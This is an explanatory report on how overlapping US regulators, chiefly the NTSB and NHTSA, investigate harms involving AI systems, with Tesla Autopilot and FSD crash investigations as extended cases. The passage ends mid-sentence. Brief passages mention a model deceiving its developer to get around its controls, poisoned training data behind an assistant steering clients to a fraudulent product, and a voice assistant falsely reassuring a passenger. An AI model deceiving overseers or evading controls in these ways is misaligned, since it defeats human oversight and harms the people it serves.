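# Which authority investigates when an AI system causes harm across several regulators' domains

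## Why can several authorities investigate the same AI failure?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or very nearly does. The job of investigating it falls to the public bodies with jurisdiction, the legal power to act on a given matter, product or company, and often several have it at once. Lawmakers have seldom created an authority specifically for AI accidents. Existing authorities for cars, medicines, banks, workplaces and advertising keep their powers when the product or workplace in question contains AI. Many bodies can therefore have the right to investigate the same failure, but there may be none with a duty to act as lead authority, the body that by law or agreement directs an investigation in which several have an interest.

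### How authorities come to overlap

Lawmakers divide regulators' work by product, place, activity and type of harm, and these divisions overlap. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration sets safety standards for nearly all food, but the Department of Agriculture does so for meat, poultry and processed eggs. President Barack Obama complained in 2011 that the Interior Department handled salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department handled them in salt water. Other agencies license an activity, such as carrying paying passengers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices a type of conduct, unfair or deceptive practices, across most of the economy.

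Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, found that agencies' responsibilities overlap in virtually every field of US regulation. Food safety alone involves fifteen federal agencies. The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to a count by Farhang and Yaver cited in the study *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has adopted Freeman and Rossi's term "shared regulatory space" because agencies rarely do exactly the same thing. More often, they have closely related responsibilities for different parts of one problem.

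Freeman and Rossi offer several explanations for why Congress gives agencies overlapping powers, sometimes deliberately. Congressional committees like the agencies they oversee to get a share of any new power. Lawmakers may want the expertise of more than one agency, or may hope that an industry will find two regulators harder to capture than one. Sometimes splitting the power is the only deal available. In Freeman and Rossi's bargaining model of vehicle-emission rules, the President, the House and the Senate each want a different balance between clean air and the interests of established carmakers. An environmental agency or a vehicle-safety agency acting alone would settle on a policy outside the range that all three accept, but if both hold the power, they are likely to end up somewhere in between. Other overlaps are accidents, produced as successive Congresses added new powers on top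 of old ones. Overlaps tend to last because neither committees nor agencies give up powers willingly.

When regulators' responsibilities overlap, one can catch what another misses. In Freeman and Rossi's example, a Coast Guard inspection of an offshore rig may still catch a danger that a lax drilling regulator overlooks. Overlap can also leave gaps in oversight. Congressional auditors who reviewed food safety in 2008 blamed the split between agencies for inconsistent oversight and poor coordination. Freeman and Rossi favour better coordination over merging agencies, but they write mostly about policymaking, where agencies that disagree can renegotiate. Investigators have less room to do that, because they can take a wrecked car apart only once and a witness's second account is rarely as good as the first.

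### What each kind of inquiry is for

Authorities can investigate the same accident for different purposes. A safety investigation looks for the causes of an event to prevent similar ones. The National Transportation Safety Board (2022), or NTSB, the independent US body that investigates transport accidents, says in its rules that its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and that they are not conducted to determine rights, liability or blame. The NTSB issues a statement of probable cause and non-binding safety recommendations.

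An enforcement investigation asks whether someone broke the law, and regulators and prosecutors conduct it differently. A regulator compares a product or a company's behaviour with a statute, a rule or the terms of a permit. Depending on its powers, it can then impose a fine, order a recall, suspend a permit or go to court. The FTC, for instance, can seek injunctions and restitution for consumers, and in some cases civil penalties. It can also investigate widely, because the FTC Act lets it pursue "any inquiry necessary to its duties", as the FTC (2025) notes in a memo on its own authority.

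Police and prosecutors investigate whether a person or company committed a crime, which they must prove to a much higher standard. Their inquiry can end in charges, a conviction, a fine or prison, but it need not displace a regulator's. The US government expects that several proceedings may arise from the same facts. Under the Justice Department's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, federal prosecutors should talk to civil and agency lawyers from the day a case comes in. They should also favour ways of gathering evidence that let them share it, which often means avoiding grand jury subpoenas. If they drop a criminal case because they cannot prove intent, they should let their civil colleagues consider a civil one. The policy also tells Department lawyers to avoid imposing duplicate fines on a company for the same misconduct.

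Legislators investigate to decide whether the law needs changing, or whether an agency is administering it properly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a committee of the US Congress must stay within its own subject area and serve a valid legislative purpose. Within those limits it can issue subpoenas, and Congress can ask a court to enforce them or seek prosecution of anyone who refuses to comply. A committee cannot fine the company or recall its product, but it can propose a bill, publish a report and hold hearings, which may embarrass a regulator as much as the company.

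The company also runs its own inquiry, which usually starts first and with the best evidence. Its engineers need to know what went wrong to fix it, and its lawyers need to know what the company may have to pay for. The result may be a software update, a voluntary recall or an internal report that nobody outside sees. A company that the NTSB admits to an investigation must tell the investigator in charge about any such inquiry and hand over its findings. Elsewhere, the company may have no such duty and little reason to share what it finds. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) judge that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn.

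### One crash, many files

An invented example shows how one incident can lead to several investigations. At dusk in a Californian city, a driverless taxi carrying one passenger turns into a side street, hits a street cleaner at work and stops across a lane of traffic. The passenger asks the taxi's voice assistant whether she can get out, and it tells her that it is safe. She gets out, and a passing van hits her and breaks her leg. Any of the following authorities could investigate.

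| Body | Why it could open a file | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| City police | A collision on a public street injured two people | A collision report, or a referral to prosecutors |
| District attorney | Someone's recklessness may amount to a crime | Charges |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The car may have a safety defect, a flaw that poses an unreasonable safety risk | A recall of every car with the flaw |
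| NTSB | The crash may hold lessons for other driverless cars | Probable cause and recommendations |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | It issues the permit to test and deploy the car | Suspension of that permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | It issues the permit to carry passengers | Suspension of that permit |
| State workplace-safety regulator | The street cleaner was at work | A penalty for an employer that broke safety rules |
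| FTC | The company's advertising may have misled passengers about safety | An injunction or restitution |
| Legislative committee | The law may not cover a case like this | Hearings, a report, a bill |
| The taxi company | It has to repair its software and faces lawsuits | An update, an internal report |

Each of these bodies would be acting within its own authority. The NTSB's rules, for example, leave other federal agencies free to investigate the same accident. But ten files do not mean ten full investigations, because an investigation has three parts that different bodies can handle.

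One question is who establishes the facts. The police get there first, measure the street and talk to witnesses, and for many purposes theirs is the only account of the scene. But they probably can't explain why the software made the car turn. That requires reconstructing what the car's sensors registered and how its software classified a person in a reflective jacket, and the taxi company's employees are best able to do that. An agency without its own engineers may end up relying on the company's version of events.

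Another is access to data. The taxi company holds the video, the sensor records and the software version, but other bodies may have a right to them. An outside body can use compulsory process, a legal demand such as a subpoena, backed by penalties or a court. It can also make disclosure a condition of a permit, or simply ask. These routes yield different amounts of evidence at different speeds, and confidentiality rules may stop a body that obtains the records from sharing them. Two agencies can therefore reach conclusions about the same crash from different evidence.

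Finally, the authorities' findings differ in whom they bind. The NTSB's determination of probable cause does not assign legal fault or require anyone to act. A recall binds the manufacturer. A DMV suspension takes the cars off the road, but a court decides who owes the passenger compensation. One body's conclusion generally does not bind another. NHTSA could close its investigation without finding a defect even as the DMV suspends the operator's permit, because a car can be free of safety defects while its operator breaches the permit's terms.

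### Why general-purpose models make it harder

This system fits the street cleaner's injury fairly well, because the car is a vehicle, its operator needs permits, and at least three agencies in the table already supervise the company that holds the records. It fits the passenger's injury less well. Suppose the taxi company bought the voice assistant from a software firm, which had built it on a large AI developer's language model.

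The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines these roles in *Article 3*, published by the European Commission. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated by others into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the example, the AI developer is the provider of the general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of the assistant, and the taxi company is the assistant's deployer. The Act was amended in 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* has the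 same wording for all three terms.

The same model could also be used in a bank's advice service and a hospital's booking line, with the same habit of giving confident reassurance without checking. The financial regulator would see a bad recommendation, the health regulator a missed emergency, and the transport agencies a broken leg. Each would examine the product it oversees, and nobody would have to notice that the three cases share a cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved question whether harm from one model across many deployments should count as one incident or many. It also points out that laws disagree about what an incident is. An event can therefore be reportable under one law but not another. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while California's law on the most advanced models also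 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt.

It is unclear what a regulator for AI models themselves would regulate. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that a tool with one purpose gives a regulator something definite to set rules about, whereas the uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size and the computing power behind it. Meanwhile, many governments work through their existing regimes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 101 laws, policies and similar instruments that bear on general-purpose AI, of which 25 govern a single sector such as finance, health or elections. These 25 come from ten of the twenty jurisdictions and contain about a quarter of the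 specific provisions in the survey. Each will tend to send a failure to its own sector's authority.

Getting the evidence is the harder problem. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case much like the taxi's, in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and three investigators look into it. The firm that deployed the assistant has its logs, its instructions to the model and the documents the assistant consulted, and can check them for tampering. Only the model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The outside regulator starts with the assistant's inputs and outputs and depends on the provider's cooperation for everything else, with no standard procedure for obtaining it. The regulator can test the model from outside, but the provider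 may have updated it in the meantime without saying so. As a result, the regulator reaches the least certain conclusion of the three, although its findings might bind someone.

Evidence may be lost while agencies decide which of them should investigate. Ezell and his co-authors want investigators to have the agent's complete activity logs, the record of changes to the system and, in serious cases, access to the model itself. By their account, in 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A legal demand can extend these periods if someone makes it in time, but an agency that spends six weeks working out whether a voice assistant counts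 as part of a vehicle could find that the logs have been deleted.

In the taxi case, the DMV and the CPUC can press the taxi company for the transcript of what the assistant told the passenger. Neither agency issues a permit to the software firm or the AI developer. The FTC might have jurisdiction over both, but only for unfair or deceptive practices. Even if another body could subpoena the developer's records, the subpoena would not give it the power to make the developer change the model.

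## Who investigates a driver-assistance crash, and who gets the car's data?

A driver-assistance system is software that steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible for the car. Tesla has sold two, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. When someone dies in a crash while one of them is on, the NTSB and NHTSA may both investigate. The NTSB can only recommend changes, while NHTSA can order a recall. NHTSA must defer to the NTSB on the physical evidence, and either agency may need the carmaker's help to read the car's records.

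### What the NTSB can do

The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it chooses which road crashes to investigate. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires it to investigate a highway accident only if "the Board selects" it, so a death in a car running on Autopilot does not oblige it to open a case. It cannot select many, since it had 416 employees in September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The NTSB's *The Party System* puts the number of accidents it investigates outside aviation at about 500 a year, including rail, marine and pipeline accidents as well as road crashes.

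When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, its investigation has priority over any other federal agency's, unless the government suspects an intentional crime. Under the board's rules, this priority gives its investigators first access to the wreckage, records and witnesses. Other agencies can take part but have no say in the finding of probable cause.

The NTSB has priority, but it is not a lead authority because it cannot direct anyone else's inquiry. Other agencies can still run their own, and under the U.S. Code they can get information directly from the companies and witnesses involved. The NTSB does not outrank the states either. Until 2024 it selected highway crashes to investigate "in cooperation with a State". Congress then changed the wording so that federal and state investigations run at the same time, and it required both sides to make sure that each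 gets the information it needs, including for a criminal case. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Authority of NTSB in highway investigations*, any federal, state or local agency that investigates the same highway crash must give the NTSB its findings.

NTSB investigators can enter the scene, inspect a company's records, take possession of a wreck and issue subpoenas. If a company ignores a subpoena, the NTSB can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The NTSB alone decides how to test the evidence, who runs the test and who watches. Its rules also give it control over extracting data, so a carmaker whose car is wrecked cannot insist on doing the download itself.

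Even with these powers, the NTSB relies on the companies it investigates. It has few specialists in any one carmaker's software, so it admits companies and agencies as parties to the investigation, and they lend it experts who work under its direction. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to be a party, and a party cannot send lawyers. The experts help gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. NTSB staff then do the analysis alone, although a party can submit proposed findings for the public file.

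A manufacturer therefore helps to establish the facts about its own product. One safeguard is to keep the parties out of the analysis, and another is to have several parties. After a plane crash, the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union all have reason to correct one another. After a car crash, the carmaker may be the only party that understands the software.

The law also protects companies that cooperate. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply that bar only to the report containing its conclusions, so litigants can use the investigators' factual reports. For example, a victim's lawyer can tell a jury how fast the car was going, but not what the NTSB concluded was the probable cause.

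### What NHTSA can do

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards without NHTSA's prior approval, and NHTSA looks for problems after the vehicles go on sale. Section 30166 of Title 49 lets it inspect vehicles and factories, subpoena documents and witnesses, and order a company to answer written questions under oath. It can use these powers without waiting for a crash, and it can ask about every car of a given model. A company that refuses risks a court order and fines of up to $21,000 per violation per day, capped at $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation.

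NHTSA's main type of enforcement investigation is the defect investigation. Its staff start with complaints, crash reports and the carmaker's own data, and open a preliminary evaluation if they see a pattern. If the concern remains, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed study that may include testing vehicles. Under Section 30118, NHTSA can then make an initial decision that a safety defect exists, let the manufacturer reply, and make a final decision and order a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses to recall the vehicles, the government has to prove its case in court.

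A carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the owners. Most recalls are therefore formally the company's own decision, though NHTSA has often pressed for it. Section 30120 requires the company to repair, replace or refund the vehicle without charge, and the repair for a software defect may be an over-the-air update. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

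NHTSA also opens more than 100 "special crash investigations" a year into individual crashes involving new technologies or other possible safety problems. These are closer to the NTSB's work, since they gather facts about one crash and do not end in a ruling on whether the vehicle is defective. Earlier investigations helped NHTSA write its air bag rules.

To hear about such crashes sooner, NHTSA used its power to demand information to issue a Standing General Order in June 2021. The order required carmakers and operators to report crashes involving driver-assistance or automated driving systems. A crash counted if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Otherwise, the figures could have excluded a crash in which the software handed back control one second before the collision. For driver-assistance systems, the company had to report within one day of learning of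 a crash if someone died or needed hospital treatment, an air bag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025. Starting that June, companies had five days to report a serious crash and no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason for reporting it was that a vehicle was towed.

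The order gives NHTSA early warning of crashes but not much evidence about them. Companies can report only what they know, so a carmaker whose cars send data back to it will tend to report more crashes than one whose cars don't. Companies can also claim confidentiality for the written description of what happened. Tesla did so, which left the public with little more than the time, place and severity of many crashes. NHTSA has to request the underlying data separately.

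### The dispute over the Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The NTSB sent two investigators and made Tesla a party to the investigation. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) describes a party agreement that forbade Tesla to release investigative information or comment on the findings without first consulting the NTSB.

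In its first statement, on 27 March, Tesla said it could not yet retrieve the car's logs because of the crash damage and was working with the authorities to recover them. It blamed the severity of the crash on the damaged state of the barrier and promised to share nothing more until the investigation ended.

Three days later, Tesla published some of what the logs contained. Autopilot had been on, with the following distance set to its minimum. Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning to put his hands on the wheel "earlier in the drive", and the car had not detected his hands for six seconds before the collision. The NTSB's preliminary report that June put the warnings more than fifteen minutes before the crash, but readers of Tesla's statement could easily have thought he ignored one as the car approached the barrier.

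An NTSB spokesman told reporters on 1 April that the agency was unhappy with Tesla's release. Musk replied the next day in a tweet, quoted in Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018), that he had a lot of respect for the NTSB but that "NHTSA regulates cars, not NTSB, which is an advisory body". He added that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately because doing otherwise would be unsafe. He then spoke to the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, over the weekend, and an NTSB spokesman said Sumwalt had found the conversation "very constructive".

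Tesla issued a statement, which Fortune dates to 10 April, denying moral and legal liability and blaming Huang. Tesla argued that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention, and that his family had said he knew Autopilot was unreliable at that spot. The family had hired a law firm by then.

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next:

| | Tesla's account | The NTSB's account |
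|---|---|---|
| Who ended the arrangement | Tesla withdrew | The NTSB removed Tesla |
| When | Tuesday, 10 April, announced late on 11 April | Sumwalt told Musk by phone on the evening of 11 April and by letter on 12 April |
| Why | The agreement would have kept it silent for more than a year while others made misleading claims about Autopilot | Tesla had published investigative information before the NTSB had checked it |

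Tesla acknowledged that the NTSB had warned it the week before that it would lose its place in the investigation if it made any further statement, and it then made one. Tesla announced its departure first, but the NTSB may already have decided to remove it. Tesla also accused the NTSB of breaking its own rules by releasing partial information, and said it would complain to Congress. Such removals were rare. NPR (2018) cited a report that the NTSB had last removed parties in 2014, when it removed UPS and a pilots' union after both commented publicly on a cargo plane crash.

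Tesla and the NTSB disagreed over who could publish evidence from an open investigation. The NTSB does not regulate cars, as Musk said and the agency acknowledges in its budget request, but that made no difference in this dispute because it had subpoena power, first access to the evidence and an agreement that Tesla had signed.

His other point, that safety information should not wait, deserves more weight. By Tesla's account, an NTSB investigation took 12 to 24 months, and thousands of people would go on using the same software during that time. The NTSB can publish early facts in a preliminary report and make urgent recommendations, which partly answers the objection. Tesla's releases dealt largely with what Huang had done wrong, and the company's liability might depend on that same question.

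### Why the NTSB needed Tesla to read the logs

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of basic data around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. Federal rules specify what these recorders must capture and require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available. Autopilot's separate logs record what the system was doing, when it warned the driver and what it detected, in a format Tesla designed for itself. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, NTSB investigators found no commercial tool for reading such data and relied on Tesla to convert it with its own software. In April 2018, the NTSB's spokesman acknowledged that the agency again needed Tesla's help to decode what the car had recorded.

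Investigators who have the memory chip therefore still need to know which signal each entry represents, its units, how often the car records it, and what it measures. Tesla's system at the time inferred whether a driver was holding the wheel from the turning force on it, so it could fail to detect hands resting lightly on the wheel. Someone who knows the sensor has to explain how much investigators can infer about the driver from a "hands not detected" entry.

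The NTSB could have used a subpoena to obtain Tesla's documents and question its engineers, whether or not Tesla was a party, but this would have been a slower way to get an explanation than having the engineers take part in the investigation. In October 2018, Congress confirmed that the NTSB's right to inspect records covers electronic ones. In May 2024, it added a provision to the U.S. Code that lets the NTSB require a manufacturer or its suppliers to hand over recorded data, along with whatever the NTSB needs to read and interpret it. The NTSB can also demand the design and performance data it needs to run its own simulations. It no longer depends on a carmaker's goodwill to read the carmaker's logs, although it still needs staff who can use what it receives.

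Party status gave the NTSB some further leverage, since a company that loses it also loses much of its view of the investigation and its influence over the factual record. NHTSA had more leverage over Tesla because it could demand data from the company's whole fleet and, if it found a defect, force a recall. Tesla itself contrasted the two agencies, citing its "strong and positive relationship" with NHTSA and a NHTSA study which, it claimed, showed 40% fewer crashes with Autopilot. Some safety experts called Tesla's reading of that study misleading. The NTSB can also send recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, and the Secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

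### The 2026 crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, near Houston, drove straight through a junction where traffic has to turn right. It hit a brick house at more than 70 mph and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The speed limit was 30 mph. The driver told the Harris County Sheriff's Office that he had been using an automated driving assistance system.

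NHTSA opened a special crash investigation on 22 June. The same day Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, posted on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph. The NTSB opened its own investigation two days later, according to TTNews' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). Tesla had therefore published the central fact from the car's data before the NTSB could have barred it, as a party to the investigation, from releasing information. NHTSA has no party system, so its investigation did not restrict Tesla in this way.

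The sequence also shows that the NTSB does not fully control the evidence. Its authority over testing and data extraction gives it control of the wreck, but Tesla's cars can transmit data to the company, and Tesla had figures to publish within three days. Tesla could choose which figures to release and when, and for three weeks its account was the only one based on data from the car.

On 15 July the NTSB released a preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), which largely supported Tesla's account. The NTSB found that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. NTSB staff stood behind this finding, which the local news site Covering Katy called independent confirmation, but it relies on data from Tesla's own equipment. Tesla is also one of only two parties to the investigation. The other, the sheriff's office, is unlikely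 to have engineers who can challenge Tesla's interpretation of how FSD behaved.

The preliminary report does not settle the cause. It describes an override through the accelerator but leaves open what the steering was doing. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) went further, describing the car as "being steered by a human". The NTSB had told reporters that it would examine the driver's engagement and performance as well as the automated system's performance, so it has not ruled the software out. Avila's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop.

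Texas prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the preliminary report. The sheriff's office was a party to the NTSB's investigation, which assigns no blame, while a criminal case over the same crash went ahead in its county. Since the law changed in 2024, the NTSB has had to coordinate with state agencies so that they get the information they need for such cases. A driver or company that talks freely to the NTSB has less reason to expect the facts to stay out of a prosecution than out of a damages suit.

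NHTSA's role is less visible to the public. By Condon's count from its records, the Katy case is one of 46 special crash investigations that NHTSA has opened into Tesla's driver-assistance and self-driving technology in the past decade. The two agencies must share relevant information with each other. NHTSA's investigation of the crash will not by itself produce a recall, but a recall could come from two wider cases that it opened before the crash. In one, which covers 3.2 million Teslas and was upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026, NHTSA is examining whether FSD fails to detect poor visibility, such as fog, or to warn drivers about it. The other began in October 2025 with more than 50 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws while using FSD.

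Neither was about a driver who floors the accelerator on a clear evening, but NHTSA could still ask whether FSD should respond differently when a driver does that near the end of a street, and it can require Tesla to answer under oath. The NTSB expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put its finding of probable cause between summer 2027 and summer 2028.

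## Why did two federal agencies reach different findings about Tesla's Autopilot?

Before the Katy crash, both agencies had examined a fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect in Autopilot, while the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's inattention. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in 2021, and by 2024 it agreed with much of the NTSB's assessment of the design.

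### Two findings on the Williston crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

Tesla notified NHTSA, which sent a team to the scene on 21 June and opened a preliminary evaluation a week later. The NTSB learned the circumstances of the crash only because NHTSA had opened the evaluation, and it sent its own investigators on 13 July, more than nine weeks after the crash.

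NHTSA started with the car's automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the sensors predict a collision. In a letter that July, NHTSA (2016) told Tesla that it would examine this system and any similar ones in use at the time. It tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen carmakers, and none said that it had designed its system to brake for crossing traffic, so by this standard Tesla's system was as good as other carmakers'.

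NHTSA closed the case on 19 January 2017. It wrote in its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), that it had identified no defect and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

In its closing report, NHTSA also calculated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, and it called such a long distraction uncommon but foreseeable. Foreseeability matters in US law because a federal appeals court held in 1975 that a risk from foreseeable misuse by owners can amount to a safety defect, a ruling NHTSA cited in a footnote. NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and NHTSA concluded that the company's safeguards appeared to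 have dealt with the risk. By then Tesla had also updated the software so that a driver who ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) came out eight months later. The board named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on the automation. The board found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against.

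The board based this conclusion partly on the car's logs. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. At one point Autopilot stayed on for almost six minutes without detecting his hands. The NTSB also objected to the detection method, since a driver can touch the steering wheel without looking at the road. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, but the car let the driver switch it on elsewhere. Tesla's update had changed how soon the warnings came, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

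The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to detect whether drivers were paying attention. It asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying that the carmakers had imposed the restrictions.

The two agencies disagreed about whether Tesla had done enough to keep the driver watching the road. They largely agreed about what happened. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, somewhat more than NHTSA's figure, but either was enough time for an attentive driver to react. Both also agreed that the car was not designed to brake for a truck crossing its path.

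### The 40% claim

NHTSA also found in its closing report that the crash rate of Tesla vehicles had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. This finding got more attention than the rest of the report. Elon Musk tweeted the sentence the same day. Fortune (2017) reported that the agency's data supported his claim that Autopilot was preventing accidents, and Tesla was still citing the figure in April 2018 during its dispute with the NTSB.

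NHTSA did not publish the data behind its finding. Quality Control Systems Corp., a research firm in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. NHTSA missed its own deadline for replying, and the firm sued in June. In July the agency told the firm it had denied the request because release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request, after a court ruled against NHTSA.

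The firm's re-analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), traced the 40% to missing mileage. NHTSA had divided the number of crashes in which an airbag inflated by the number of miles driven, before and after each car received Autosteer:

| | Airbag crashes | Miles counted | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 86 | 64.8 million | 1.33 |
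| After Autosteer | 192 | 235.9 million | 0.81 |

This calculation needs each car's odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next one after it, and for many cars these were far apart or the earlier one was missing. NHTSA left out the miles in between but kept the crashes. In one group of 14,260 cars, it counted 15 crashes before Autosteer but no miles. Across the whole data set, 18 of the 86 crashes before Autosteer had no matching miles. Removing those 18 crashes, with no other corrections, reduces the fall in the crash rate from 39% to about 22%.

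The two mileage readings matched for 5,714 cars, 13% of the total, so the mileage data for those cars was complete. Their crash rate rose by 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

The re-analysis shows that NHTSA had no sound basis for its figure, but not that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous. Quality Control Systems Corp. would not vouch for the data, and its statistical model produced the odd result that cars driven further were less likely to have had an airbag crash. The comparison also covered all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. A better study could have used Teslas of the same model and year that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA had not asked Tesla about those. According to the firm, NHTSA had begun describing its own assessment as "cursory" by May 2018.

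The NTSB concluded in its Williston report that nobody could determine the safety effects of systems like Autopilot without reliable data on how many miles people drove with them. It gave no figure of its own and recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report that data.

### Mountain View

The board examined the same design again in the Mountain View investigation, from which it had removed Tesla and which it finished in 2020. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot steered Walter Huang's car out of its lane and towards the barrier because of the system's limitations. Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

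Tesla had blamed the severity of the crash on the damaged barrier, and the NTSB largely agreed. The barrier's crash cushion had not worked since an earlier collision. The board blamed the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage and the state transport department for being slow to repair it.

The NTSB's criticism of NHTSA was unusually direct. It found that NHTSA's defect investigators had not looked thoroughly at how far drivers were misusing Autopilot, the foreseeable consequences, or whether the driver monitoring worked. It also objected that NHTSA's general approach to automated driving was to wait for problems to occur. It asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, the foreseeable misuse and the ability to use it outside its intended conditions posed an unreasonable risk to safety, which is NHTSA's legal test for a defect, and to enforce the law if it found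 one.

Tesla had by then left the Williston recommendations unanswered for more than two years. The other five carmakers had replied.

*Tesla, Feds clash over release of fatal crash information* (Krisher, 2018) reported that NHTSA and the NTSB were both examining the Mountain View crash, along with a January 2018 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla hit a fire engine parked on a freeway. NHTSA did not open another defect investigation into Autopilot until August 2021, in response to a series of crashes like the one with the fire engine.

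### NHTSA's second investigation

NHTSA upgraded the new case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA22-002, in June 2022. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its closing summary, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for example because the other vehicle was at fault, the data were too thin or Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

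- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road while using Autosteer.
- In 111, the driver had switched Autosteer off without meaning to, usually by nudging the wheel, and the car left the road.

All 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died, were in the group of 211. In a companion document, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA explained how it judged whether drivers were paying attention. It could measure how long the hazard was in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could check how drivers reacted, 82% either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.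 One of the fatal crashes closely resembled Williston. In July 2023, a Tesla on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with a great deal of freedom to operate, which made Tesla an outlier among carmakers. It treated several features of the design quite differently from the way it had in 2017:

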